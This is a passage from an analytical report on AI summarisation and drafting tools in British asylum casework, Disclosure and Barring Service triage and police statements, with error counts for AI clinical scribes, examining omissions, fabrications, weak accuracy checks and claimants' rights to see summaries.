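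A specialist might instead fail a summary that omits the second arrest because it is useless as an introduction to the case. The rule allows this, and it may explain some of the 45 failures. But whether an omission counts against a summary then depends on how each specialist understands "useful", and the word "orientation" sets a low standard. A missing detail is easier to forgive when the summary gets more of the claim's general shape right, even if the claim depends on that detail.

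The Home Office could make a score of 2 or below for relevance a failure, as it is for consistency, with a small change to the form. Every summary leaves things out, and none would pass if any omission meant failure. But this rule would still tolerate the loss of peripheral facts, because the relevance criterion concerns only the most important ones. The specialists have already scored the summaries, so the department could also work out how many of the 139 passes would have failed under this rule, but it has not published that number.

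The Home Office refused to release the prompt, citing cyber security and possible abuse of the system, so outsiders can't tell what the model has been told to keep. Du and colleagues found that asking a model to preserve uncertainty made it turn fewer hedged medical findings into definite ones, so it matters whether the Home Office's prompt includes such an instruction.

### Whether decision-makers read the whole transcript

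The Home Office's main response to these concerns is that the summaries do not decide claims. Norris told Parliament on 28 April that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a spokesperson told WIRED in October that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information.

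If every decision-maker reads the whole transcript, most errors in the summary should do little harm. They will learn about the second arrest, for example, even if the summary omits it. The lawyers accept this, writing that no issue would arise if decision-makers properly considered all the source material. Some risk would remain, because a person who has just read that the claim is about politics may pay less attention to a passage about something else.

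They doubt that decision-makers check each summary against the full transcript, because they would then save little or no time. They suspect that people rely on the summaries to a material extent. The pilot measured the 23-minute saving while people reviewed transcripts, so Illingworth argues more bluntly that the saving exists only because the summary replaces part of the reading.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, and a decision-maker who conducted the interview weeks earlier might still read the full transcript once and use the summary instead of rereading it. Knowing the outline of a story also makes the full version quicker to read. At 240 words a minute, a person can read nearly 12,000 words in 49 minutes. That may or may not cover an average transcript, because the Home Office didn't publish the average length.

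Nobody interviewed after the pilot thought the summary had influenced their decisions. But people are bad at noticing that kind of influence, and anyone who reported it would have been admitting that they relied on something their employer had told them not to rely on.

Conditions in the asylum system make shortcuts more likely. Tuckett (2026), the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reported in *An inspection of asylum casework* that managers concentrated on productivity, with little or no equivalent emphasis on quality. Decision-making units had missed their quality targets for over two years. Electronic Immigration Network reports that 882 decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, typically after about 11 months in post. The inspection took place before the summarisation tool went live, so it could not assess the tool's effect, but it does describe the staff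 who now use the tool, many of whom are new, hurried and trained on a compressed course.

Inexperienced staff may also gain the most from a good summary. Decision quality was 52% before the tool was introduced, so human reading was clearly imperfect, and a summary that directed a tired decision-maker to the right part of a transcript could prevent mistakes. The pilot version was badly suited to this because it gave no references to the transcript. Its designers left them out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some users said this was why they saved so little time. The lawyers suggest a tool that lists the paragraphs where a claimant describes, for example, torture. This index could still miss a paragraph, but it would direct people to the claimant's own words and make fabrications easy to catch.

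Routine checks do not establish whether caseworkers read everything. The department's quality reviews of decisions check whether the caseworker considered all the documents, but according to Illingworth they do not cover the summary. The lawyers recommend an audit trail of each step. A log of whether a decision-maker opened the transcript, and for how long, would identify cases in which they cannot have read it, though it would not prove that they read it carefully in the others.

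The national figures so far show little sign of the promised efficiency. Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. Staffing and policy could easily explain both changes, so they are not evidence that the tool slows decisions down. But they also don't support accepting its errors in return for speed.

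### A summary that the claimant cannot see

Claimants or their lawyers can get the transcript and audio of the interview and correct the record. This is better than in social work, where suppliers may delete the recording within weeks. But the Home Office does not show claimants the summary, and Anna Turley, who replaced Norris as minister, confirmed in August that they are "not specifically told AI has been used". The reason given in an earlier freedom of information reply was that the summary is an additional aid and the decision-maker still has to review the full transcript.

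This excludes the person best able to notice what is missing. The man in the invented interview would see at once that his summary did not mention the second arrest. He also has an interest in a complete record, whereas the mother in the home visit might have preferred a note without the bruise. A claimant could try to add something he never said, but staff could check any correction against the transcript.

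The legal opinion, from March 2026, concludes that procedural fairness gives claimants a common-law right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claim and how, and to receive the output. The argument is strongest for the interview summary, because the summary condenses sensitive information that the claimant supplied and can readily correct. The lawyers consider the Home Office's current failure to tell claimants likely to be unlawful.

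They find further grounds in other areas of law:

- Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and gives people rights to see their data and have errors put right. It also lets them have incomplete data completed, which would suit an omission. An exemption exists where using these rights would prejudice immigration control, but the lawyers could not see how it would apply here.
- Public law requires a decision-maker to consider all relevant evidence. If a summary filters out a fact and the decision-maker relies on the summary, the decision may be open to challenge. So may a decision based on a summary that gets an important fact wrong.
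- Before adopting a tool, a public body must make adequate inquiries about it. For a decision as serious as asylum, the lawyers think this includes measuring the tool's inaccuracies and its effect on the quality of decisions. They regard the pilot as insufficient.
- Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids sending people back to face torture or inhuman treatment, and requires a rigorous assessment of that risk. The lawyers think AI summaries can be compatible with this if there are proper safeguards and a person makes the decision.

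A campaigning organisation paid for this opinion, and no court has endorsed it. It relies on public information from before the rollout. One of its criticisms is that decision-makers have no clear guidance to consider all the source material, but it also quotes the Home Office's reply that they must review the full transcript. Even if they do, a claimant could still object that it was unfair for an official to read an account of his life that he had no chance to correct.

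Refused claimants can usually appeal to a tribunal, which may correct a decision that overlooked the second arrest. But appeals are slow and expensive, and unlikely to reveal why the arrest was overlooked. If the refusal letter didn't mention it, the man's lawyer would not know whether the summary left it out or the decision-maker read about it and gave it no weight. No case appears to have come to light in which a faulty summary changed an asylum decision, but few could as long as claimants don't know that a summary exists.

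Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend the tool and commission an independent audit. When the organisation reported on 12 October, ministers had no plans for an audit. Bot Mutiny's account of the WIRED story, from later that month, says the borders inspector had asked the campaigners for more information while choosing topics for the following year. The inspector's office would not confirm what it was considering. The Home Office said it had already committed to publishing updated evaluations of the rollout. On 17 November, *AI is creating a 'digital hostile environment', report warns* (Elton, 2026) covered a further warning that the public does not know how the department is using AI.

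## Summaries of referrals to the Disclosure and Barring Service

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), a public body sponsored by the Home Office, decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its caseworkers now also get AI summaries, but these cover a file of evidence from several sources rather than a single interview. The DBS tool first searches the file for relevant passages, and a model then summarises them. A summary can therefore omit a fact because the search missed it, even if the model summarises those passages accurately.

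### What DBS decides

DBS keeps two barred lists, one for work with children and one for work with vulnerable adults. According to the *Disclosure and Barring Service Annual Report and Accounts* (2026), almost 110,000 people are on the lists, and the service added 6,431 in the year to March 2026. A barred person who seeks such work commits an offence, and so does an employer who knowingly hires them for it.

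Some cases begin automatically after a conviction or caution for certain offences. Others begin with a referral, usually from an employer, council, health trust or professional regulator. Employers must refer anyone they have removed from working with children or vulnerable adults because the person harmed one of them or might do so. They send disciplinary minutes, witness statements, dismissal letters and social services records. DBS can require some organisations to hand over information but cannot investigate for itself, so it may never learn of a bruise that a social worker's note left out.

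DBS's guide to the process, updated in 2024, sets out five stages for cases that are not automatic. A caseworker first checks whether there is evidence of harmful conduct or a risk of harm, and whether the person has done relevant work or might do so in future. The caseworker then gathers more evidence and decides what probably happened, assesses the future risk, invites the person to reply, and makes a final decision. DBS can close the case at any stage. The AI summary is used at triage, a caseworker's first look at a new case, which appears to correspond to the first stage.

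### How the tool builds a summary

In mid-October 2026 DBS published a transparency record for its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool. The official guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, covers public bodies' records for certain tools, including those with "a significant influence on a decision-making process". Illingworth (2026) quotes and analyses the DBS record in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*. The tool produces a PDF for every referral made through the online portal, which received over 83% of referrals last year. The PDF is attached automatically when a caseworker first opens the case. About 16 triage caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 cases a month.

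Three models do the work, all on Amazon's Bedrock platform. Illingworth describes what each one is for, and the search presumably works in the standard way:

1. A small Nvidia model writes captions for images in the evidence, so that a text search can find them.
2. An Amazon model, Titan, converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings.
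3. The tool converts a question into an embedding too, and retrieves the passages closest to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for a question $q$ and a passage $p$ is

$$\text{similarity}(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

4. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, a model that anyone can download and run, writes the summary from the retrieved passages. Each point carries a citation to the document it came from.
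5. Two automated checks test the text. A reasoning check tests whether each response "logically follows from the available evidence", and a grounding check tests whether it adds anything that the retrieved passages do not support.

The citations clearly improve on the Home Office's pilot summaries, which gave no references to the transcript. If the model invents a police caution, the grounding check may catch it, and a caseworker who follows the citation will find no caution in the document.

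But both checks measure only precision. Even with access to the entire file, the reasoning check would still test only the sentences the model wrote, as many LLM judges do.

With retrieval, coverage depends on two steps:

$$\text{coverage of the file} = \text{share of relevant facts retrieved} \times \text{share of those that the summary keeps}$$

If the search finds 80% of the relevant facts and the model keeps 95% of those, the summary contains 76% of the relevant facts. A perfect grounding check would not change that figure.

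### A letter that the search misses

Suppose a primary school dismisses a teaching assistant for driving a pupil home without permission and refers him to the DBS. The file includes papers from a school where he used to work, including a photograph of a handwritten letter from 2021 in which a mother complains that he drove her son home and told the boy to keep it secret.

The captioning model describes the photograph as "a handwritten letter on lined paper" and does not transcribe it. The tool then searches for concerns about the man's conduct towards children and retrieves the three closest passages. All the details and scores here are invented.

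| Document | Text that the search compares | Similarity | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal letter | "Dismissed for driving a pupil home without permission" | 0.74 | Yes |
| Hearing minutes | "He accepted that he had broken the policy on lifts" | 0.69 | Yes |
| Headteacher's statement | "We had no previous concerns about his work here" | 0.66 | Yes |
| Job description | "Supports children aged seven to eleven in class" | 0.52 | No |
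| Photograph of the 2021 letter | "A handwritten letter on lined paper" | 0.21 | No |

The model writes three sentences, which state that the school dismissed him for giving a pupil a lift without permission, that he accepted he had broken the policy, and that the school had no previous concerns about his work there. Each sentence cites the right document. The summary passes both checks because the retrieved passages support everything in it. Its precision is 100%, but if the file contains four relevant facts, its coverage is 75% because it omits the earlier allegation.

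The sentence about previous concerns makes the omission worse. It is true of the second school, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that nobody had ever complained about him.

A caseworker who read only the summary might reasonably see one broken rule and no sign of harm, and close the case. The letter describes the same behaviour at another school, with a request for secrecy, and would be a strong reason to send the case on. Checking every citation would not help, because the citations lead only to documents the search found, so the caseworker has to open the photograph.

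A captioning model that transcribed the handwriting might prevent this error, but a search can fail in other ways. If it returns a fixed number of passages, they can all come from a dozen pages about the dismissal, and the search then misses one paragraph about an earlier job. Illingworth also mentions documents that are never included in the search. An earlier referral in DBS's own files could be one, if the tool reads only the documents sent with the new referral. The DBS guide lists earlier referrals as possible evidence of "cumulative behaviour" in the second stage, so a case could be closed at the first stage before anyone looks for them. Brent made a similar mistake when nobody followed the link to Victoria Climbié's June referral.

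For shorter files, DBS may not need the search. At 400 words a page, a 60-page file is about 24,000 words, which GPT OSS 120B can process at once. The model could still miss the allegation, and it would still depend on captions for images, but no search would have discarded the page beforehand. A simpler safeguard would be to list every document the summary does not cite. In the invented case, the photograph would be on that list, and the caseworker would know to open it.

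### Who can object to a mistake

A summary can also make an innocent person look dangerous. The tool might attribute a colleague's misconduct to the teaching assistant, or omit a witness who cleared him. Illingworth acknowledges that such a mistake could end a career, but worries more about cases that wrongly stop at triage.

The procedure gives that view some support. When DBS is "minded to bar" someone, it sends them its findings, its reasons and a copy of all the information it relied on. They have eight weeks to reply, can ask for longer, and can get help from a friend, union or solicitor. DBS then reassesses the case. The teaching assistant would know that the misconduct was someone else's, and he could name the missing witness even if he never saw the AI summary.

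If DBS bars him anyway, he can seek permission to appeal on the ground that it made a mistake of fact or law. In the Upper Tribunal's *AA v Disclosure and Barring Service* (2025), a judge found mistakes of fact and material mistakes of law in a barring decision and sent the case back for a fresh decision. The case number dates from 2023 and the judgment from July 2025, so even a successful challenge can take a long time. People barred automatically for the most serious category of offences have no right of appeal.

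When DBS closes a case, it writes to tell the person referred that it will take no further action. In the invented case, the teaching assistant receives that letter and has no reason to complain. The mother who wrote in 2021 may not know that DBS has a file on him. The school that dismissed him could object if it heard the outcome, but it may not know that the file contains the mother's letter. A child he works with later cannot contest the decision, because nobody has told the family about it.

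| | Case wrongly closed at triage | Case wrongly sent on |
|---|---|---|
| Next step | DBS takes no further action | More evidence, and usually a risk assessment |
| Person DBS writes to | The person referred, who benefits from the mistake | The person referred, if DBS is minded to bar them |
| Who could correct it | A quality reviewer, or someone who makes a new referral | Later caseworkers, the person referred and a tribunal |
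| Likely harm if nobody does | He may harm another child | He loses his work and reputation |

The number of later decisions matters too. Suppose triage wrongly passed on 100 cases, and each of the four later stages stopped half of those that reached it. About 6 would still end in a bar. Wrongly closed cases, however, would all stay closed unless a quality check or a new referral reopened them.

In 2025–26, DBS concluded 260 appeals and kept the person on the barred list in 152 of them. It removed 70 people after new information emerged, 26 because it could not defend the original decision, and 12 after a full hearing. Most of the original decisions were made without the AI tool, but the figures show that appeals do reveal mistaken bars. DBS closed 22,166 barring cases that year. If each new bar counts as one of them, about 15,700 ended without a bar, and there is no equivalent count of the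 mistakes among those.

DBS reports a "quality rate of closure" of 99.94%, based on cases closed in the previous three years that it later judged to have the wrong outcome. For a year's 22,166 closures, the remaining 0.06% would be about 13 cases. The rate covers mistakes in both directions, but a case counts against it only if someone discovers the outcome was wrong. If the caseworker misses the mother's letter and nobody reopens the file, the case counts as correct. An AI tool that caused more wrongful closures could therefore leave the rate almost unchanged for years.

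### Required reading and 140 test cases

The DBS record lists five risks, including inaccuracies and omissions in the summary, and caseworkers placing "undue reliance" on it. Caseworkers must review the source material, and they still make every decision. DBS also lists training, guidance, management oversight and checks on a sample of cases as safeguards.

Illingworth objects that every measure against over-reliance amounts to an instruction to the person relying on the tool. That is fair for training, guidance and required reading, but managers and quality reviewers might also notice a mistake. How much they add depends on how well people review drafts, and on whether the reviewers read the file or only the summary and its citations. A reviewer who starts from the same summary could also miss the photograph.

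The workload suggests that the reading rule is demanding. Sixteen people sharing 1,200 cases a month have 75 each, or between three and four per working day. That allows about two hours per case before subtracting time for leave, meetings and other work. A 60-page file of 24,000 words takes 100 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, which leaves little time to think about it. Many files may be much shorter and so easier to read in full. A summary saves the most time on long files, but these are also the files where staff are most tempted to skip pages and where a search can miss the most.

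DBS has a reasonable case for wanting help, because referrals from employers and similar organisations rose by about 9% last year, after rises of 14% and 32% in the two years before. In its business plan, DBS (2026) says it wants AI and automation to reduce manual effort, improve accuracy and strengthen safeguarding. In its annual report, DBS credits new technologies, including AI summaries, with better productivity and support for decisions, but gives no measurements for the summaries. It also rates the risk of failing to manage new technologies, including AI, as red.

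DBS tested the tool in three steps before the public beta, in which caseworkers use it on live cases while development continues. It used invented data first, then 15 redacted training cases of no more than 60 pages each, then about 140 real cases. The real cases were the most useful test because real files contain bad scans, repeated documents and stray photographs that a test author might not think to invent. The training cases were a weak test of whether the search can find one paragraph in a very long file, because they were so short.

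According to Illingworth, nobody has published how often the summaries are right. A perfect result in the last step would still have left a good deal of doubt. If all 140 summaries had been faultless, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of faulty ones would be

$$1 - 0.05^{1/140} \approx 2.1\%$$

At 1,200 cases a month, that would allow for up to 25 faulty summaries, if the test cases resembled the live ones. The result would also depend on how DBS checked the summaries. Testers who compared each summary with its citations would have passed the one about the teaching assistant.

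## Police statements and reports drafted by language models

Some police forces use models to write evidence, whereas the Home Office and DBS tools condense evidence that people have already recorded. Hertfordshire Constabulary in England tried this with ADA (Anathem Digital Assistant), a tool for video interviews with people reporting domestic abuse. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) assessed its first version. ADA transcribed the audio after the interview, then took two or three minutes to draft a witness statement on the standard court form. It also drafted a handover summary and material for a risk assessment. The officer corrected the statement, and the witness read and signed it.

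### Details that nobody gave

ADA's error log includes the sentence "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although the witness had not described the woman at all. Another draft described a man as having "a known history of violence, although he has never been violent towards me", which was not in the interview. A third included invented details of clear weather and an unobstructed view of two people outside a house, and a fourth put a threat at about 18:00 when the witness had given no time.

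Details like these are easy to overlook because a thorough statement would normally contain them. They can matter a great deal, because a defence lawyer who disputes an identification will ask how well the witness could see.

The log shows that ADA invented evidence, but not how often it did so. Fabrications became rarer as the developers adjusted the tool, and interviewees said that omissions were common. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird analysed statements from test transcripts and closed cases, and they report no prosecution affected by an ADA error.

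They also compared ADA's statement with an officer's statement from the same interview. The officer wrote that the woman's partner knocked the phone from her hand as she called 999, while ADA wrote that he took it and disconnected the call. The officer gave the date of an assault, but ADA put it on "a Sunday morning". The officer wrote that the man put his hands around her neck and did not squeeze, while ADA called the assault an attempt to strangle her. The evaluators did not report which version was closer to the recording, so ADA may have overstated the violence she described or the officer may have understated it.

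A model can also introduce errors before drafting begins, because some systems use one to correct the speech recogniser's wording and speaker labels. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that this can add new errors if developers have not trained the model further for the task. If the correction moved "I'll kill you" from a man's lines to a woman's, a statement drafted from the corrected transcript would attribute the threat to the wrong person.

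### One invented line, from interview to trial

Calder and colleagues consider how such errors could affect a criminal case in England and Wales. Most of their 42 examples are hypothetical and concern tools that police might adopt within five years. They do not measure how often errors change decisions, which would require experiments or a study of real cases.

Suppose a woman tells an officer that her former partner threatened her outside her flat and that a neighbour heard him. The draft adds ADA's line about a known history of violence, never directed at her, and she signs the statement without noticing the addition.

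The investigating officer relies on the statement, and whoever assesses the risk to her may rely on it too. The supposed history could raise the urgency of her case, and the assurance that he has never hurt her could lower it. If the draft had instead left out the neighbour, an investigator who read only the statement would have no reason to visit him.

The police then decide whether to charge the man, or the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) does if the offence is more serious. The CPS first asks whether the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction. The invented history could make a weak case look strong enough to charge, and leaving out the neighbour could mean that a strong case ends in a lesser charge or none.

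After a charge, the prosecution gives the defence its evidence and a schedule of unused material, which lists relevant items that the prosecution does not rely on. Calder and colleagues say that even if an officer deletes the invented line before the woman signs, the faulty draft should still go on the schedule, where the defence could use it to suggest that she changed her account. Many rounds of innocent editing could also look like police influence.

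The man's solicitor uses the same papers to advise him on his plea. If conviction looks likely, he may plead guilty to a charge he could have fought. Calder and colleagues cite official figures showing that 73% of magistrates' court cases and 61% of Crown Court cases end in a guilty plea. A guilty plea means there is no trial, so no barrister questions the witness about her statement. The invented line could also end up in the case summary used at sentencing, and then influence decisions about prison and parole.

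If he pleads not guilty, she gives evidence from memory. She may mention that he once slapped her, and his barrister will ask why her signed statement says he was never violent towards her. Her truthful answer would make her look unreliable, and the court might acquit a guilty man. The court could also rule the "history of violence" inadmissible. In the Crown Court, the judge can decide this without the jury present, but magistrates decide both law and fact, so they will already have read it.

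Witnesses read the draft themselves, a safeguard that asylum claimants lack, but their memory is a weaker check than a recording. In *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?*, Milne describes the "misinformation effect", in which inaccurate information encountered after an event changes what people remember. A witness who reads that a threat came at 18:00 may come to remember that time even if it is wrong.

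An AI fabrication has already informed a police decision, although it came from a search and not from a drafted statement. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) describes how Microsoft Copilot gave West Midlands Police an account of disorder at a football match that never took place. The force used this account to prepare material on a proposed ban on visiting supporters in November 2025.

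### Draft One and the frog

The main report-writing product in the United States is Draft One, made by Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. According to Police Magazine, the camera uploads its audio for automatic transcription, and a draft is ready within five minutes of the incident ending. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes police use of such tools, examined manuals and police records and found that a variant of ChatGPT writes the report from the recorded speech, without the video (EFF, 2025). The draft contains bracketed gaps where officers can add what they saw, but officers can also delete the gaps. They then sign a statement that they have reviewed the text.

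In Heber City, Utah, AI software drafted a police report in which an officer turned into a frog. A sergeant explained that the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) notes that the city was trying two products at the time and that local station FOX 13 attributed the report to Draft One. The department kept using AI and added more review.

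Nobody would charge a suspect because of that report, but a crime drama on the television could have supplied a threat or a confession that fitted the incident. A model that works from audio alone has no images to show that a voice comes from a television.

### Time and quality

Police who favor these tools point first to the time officers spend on paperwork. An Oklahoma City sergeant told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2024), that writing up an hour-long search for suspects would normally take another 30 to 45 minutes. Short-staffed departments in Michigan are now turning to Draft One, which Axon calls "a force multiplier", according to *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (Daily Press, 2026).

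Police departments report large time savings. Fort Collins, Colorado, told Police Magazine that the time spent writing reports fell by 82%. KQED reported that the same department averaged 8 minutes a report with the tool and 23 without, a 65% reduction. Officers using a different system, described in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), estimated that it saved them nearly 22 minutes a report.

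*No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial of Draft One by Adams and colleagues, found no improvement in writing speed. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Adams, a former police officer, had expected the tool to save some time. Many officers still believed that it made them faster, according to Techdirt. EFF reported that Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because reviewing the drafts used up much of the time saved.

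| Where | Tool | Basis of the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Collins | Draft One | Department's own figures | 65% or 82% less writing time |
| Officers using another system | Unnamed | Users' estimates | 42% less writing time |
| One US department | Draft One | Randomised trial | No significant change |
| Anchorage | Draft One | Department's three-month trial | No significant saving |
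| Hertfordshire | ADA | Force records | 18.5 minutes more per incident |

The Hertfordshire average understates the delay in the most important cases. Calls that led to an investigation took 54 minutes longer with ADA, while calls that did not involve a crime took 14 minutes longer. The average increase is close to the lower figure because only about 11% of calls needed a statement. But few incidents involved ADA, and officers were still helping to develop it, so a mature version might do better.

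Like the social workers who no longer had to type, some Hertfordshire officers could also pay more attention to the person in front of them, and they could think more about their questions. An officer with dyslexia reported "huge" time savings and better statements. Experienced writers gained less, because they spent longer correcting the drafts.

Axon (2024) reported that 24 outside reviewers scored Draft One's narratives significantly better than officers' own for terminology and coherence. The reviewers did not know which narratives the tool had drafted. Neither terminology nor coherence shows whether the events happened as described.

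In a more recent study, 92 police supervisors rated 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that opposes the technology, the supervisors could not tell which reports were AI-assisted. Their ratings of overall quality showed no reliable difference, but they rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower for accuracy (p = 0.038). The estimated effect would move a typical report from the 50th percentile for accuracy to the 36th.

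That accuracy result reflects how accurate the reports seemed to readers, so it is more a warning than a measurement of errors. Accuracy was one of five ratings, and the result would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing all five. Adams co-wrote both this study and the trial, so the independent evidence on Draft One comes largely from one group of researchers.

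### Who introduced the sentence

When EFF investigated in 2025, Axon's Draft One did not save its first draft. The officer pasted the text into a report, and the original disappeared when the window closed. An Axon product manager said this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the software generated or what the officer wrote.

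With the recording, the first draft and the signed report, an investigator can usually trace a disputed statement:

| In the recording | In the first draft | In the signed report | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | The software added it and the officer left it in |
| No | No | Yes | The officer added it, perhaps from something seen |
| No | Yes | No | The software added it and the officer removed it |
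| Yes | No | No | The software left it out and the officer did not restore it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The officer removed it |

Without the first draft, the top two rows look identical, and so do the bottom two. An officer who lied could then blame the software, and an honest officer could not prove that the software was at fault. Telling an invented sentence from an accurate one requires the recording, and separating the recogniser's mistakes from the drafting model's also requires the original transcript.

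Axon defends discarding drafts by arguing that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every version. EFF replies that a Draft One report, unlike a word-processed one, has two authors, the officer and the software. That difference is a good reason to keep the software's version, but in Hertfordshire, disclosing every version meant reporting at least three extra documents to the CPS. Keeping the draft without the recording could also hurt an honest witness, because anything the software invented would look like something she had said. With the recording, the prosecution could show that she never said it.

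Axon might also have a commercial interest in what reports contain. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Stanley (2026) warns that a company selling other police technology could train its model to hide that technology's use or make it look good. Retained drafts would make this easier to investigate.

California now requires police agencies to keep the first draft of an AI-drafted report for as long as they keep the final report. The governor signed the law, SB 524, on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, these reports must name the program, carry the officer's signature confirming that the facts are correct, and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The law's sponsor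 says in a California State Senate press release that agencies must also identify who created the report and which footage was used.

These rules would let a court distinguish most of the cases in the table, as long as the footage survives. The definition of a first draft may leave a gap. Another California Legislature analysis quotes it as "the initial document or narrative produced solely by AI", which does not clearly cover a second version generated by an officer who disliked the first. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, instead refused to accept any police narrative written with AI help.

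England and Wales have no agreed rule on which drafts and prompts police must keep, according to Calder and colleagues. In 2026 Alex Murray, head of the national centre Police.AI, told forces to pause some uses of AI, including for court statements. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* reports that he said such tools must be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt". Police.AI is nevertheless piloting tools that prepare and check case files, and plans to roll them out nationally in 2027. It hopes they will reduce workloads and speed up charging decisions.

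An investigation in Derbyshire illustrates why police may need to keep prompts too. Irish Legal News' *Police officer suspended after allegedly using AI to bias evidence* reports an allegation that a detective asked a chatbot to maximise the impact of victims' statements and write case summaries that would support charges. Police Professional reported in August that several rape convictions were under review and that nobody had been charged. The allegation is of deliberate misuse, not a model's mistake. Comparing the draft with the recording could expose exaggeration, but only the prompt would show whether the officer had asked for it.

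## Errors counted in AI-drafted clinical notes

Medicine has error counts for AI-drafted notes, which social work, asylum casework and barring decisions lack. About 40% of British GPs say they have used an AI scribe, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*. Researchers can test these tools on simulated consultations, which give them a full transcript without putting a real patient's privacy at risk. Published error rates range from about 1% of sentences to nearly every note. Some of that range reflects real differences between tools, but much of it comes from how researchers count errors.

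### One note in three

Fox and colleagues put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes for *One note in three*, their 2026 census of scribe errors. They collected 565 notes, because one product wrote two for each consultation. The consultations were 57 recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 simulated American appointments and 40 scenarios that the team wrote.

Claude Opus 5 read each note twelve times, looking for one kind of error in each of eleven readings and for anything else in the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then checked each of these against the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings. Some of them describe the same mistake, and the team's estimates of the number of distinct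 errors range from about 265 to 529.

At least one surviving finding appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The scribes had no patient record to draw on, so some errors might not occur in a hospital whose system supplies the patient's details. For example, one patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%, assuming that a record would have prevented every such error. A record would not, however, correct the scribes' tendency to fill gaps in the audio with specific details instead of marking them as unknown.

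The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medicines. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In another 53 findings, all from one product, the note left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated aloud.

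A doctor on the team checked 21 of the 618 findings and upheld 20, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. Between them, they also reviewed 13 candidates that the models had rejected and judged every one a genuine error. This suggests that the models were too strict, though the clinicians may have tended to agree with anything flagged.

The census has no human-written notes for comparison, so it can't show whether AI scribes write worse notes than doctors do. A scribe company's own study, which Fox and colleagues cite, found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same appointments.

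### Examinations over the telephone

Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations after telephone calls. These examinations account for 42 of the findings, which come from ten consultations and amount to about 13 distinct errors. No rate can be calculated because the collection does not reliably label which of the other consultations took place by telephone.

A note can record a patient's words accurately but mislead by placing them under the examination heading. If a caller says that her rash is red and raised, a checker will find those words in the transcript, but the heading implies that the clinician saw the rash. A later doctor may then see no need to look at it. Similarly, one note presented a temperature that the patient had taken at home as a clinical measurement. The scribe had also changed it to 13.7°C, which is obviously wrong.

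### The same notes under a more lenient reviewer

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their result depended on the instructions given to the reviewing models. They had Claude Opus 5 review the same candidate errors again for 115 of the notes, this time with instructions to keep any candidate that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

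| Reviewer of the 115 notes | Instruction | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if worth correcting | 96.5% |

"One note in three" is therefore near the bottom of a very wide range, and none of these rates is the true one. The lenient count includes a lot of text placed under the wrong heading, much of which would never change a decision, so the strict count is closer to the number of consequential errors.

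The count is weakest on omissions. The models upheld 24.6% of candidate fabrications but only 6.1% of candidate omissions. A suspected fabrication can be checked against the transcript, but there is nearly always a defensible reason for a note to leave something out. At the rate for fabrications, the models would have upheld 316 of the 1,284 candidate omissions instead of 78. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, ten were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. That is reasonable if the next reader reads the whole note, but less reasonable if she goes straight to one section.

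Companies can report lower error rates by narrowing what they count as an error. Fox and colleagues cite work by researchers at a documentation company in which the share of notes flagged for hallucination fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once the researchers accepted reasonable clinical inferences as supported. NHS England requires organisations that adopt an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but it sets no standard for calculating it.

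Fox and colleagues work at Composo and build evaluation tools, so they stand to gain commercially if buyers worry about errors. They published their prompts and all 618 findings, which lets others repeat the method. But they did not name the products or release the notes, so nobody else can check the results for each product.

### Three audits dominated by omissions

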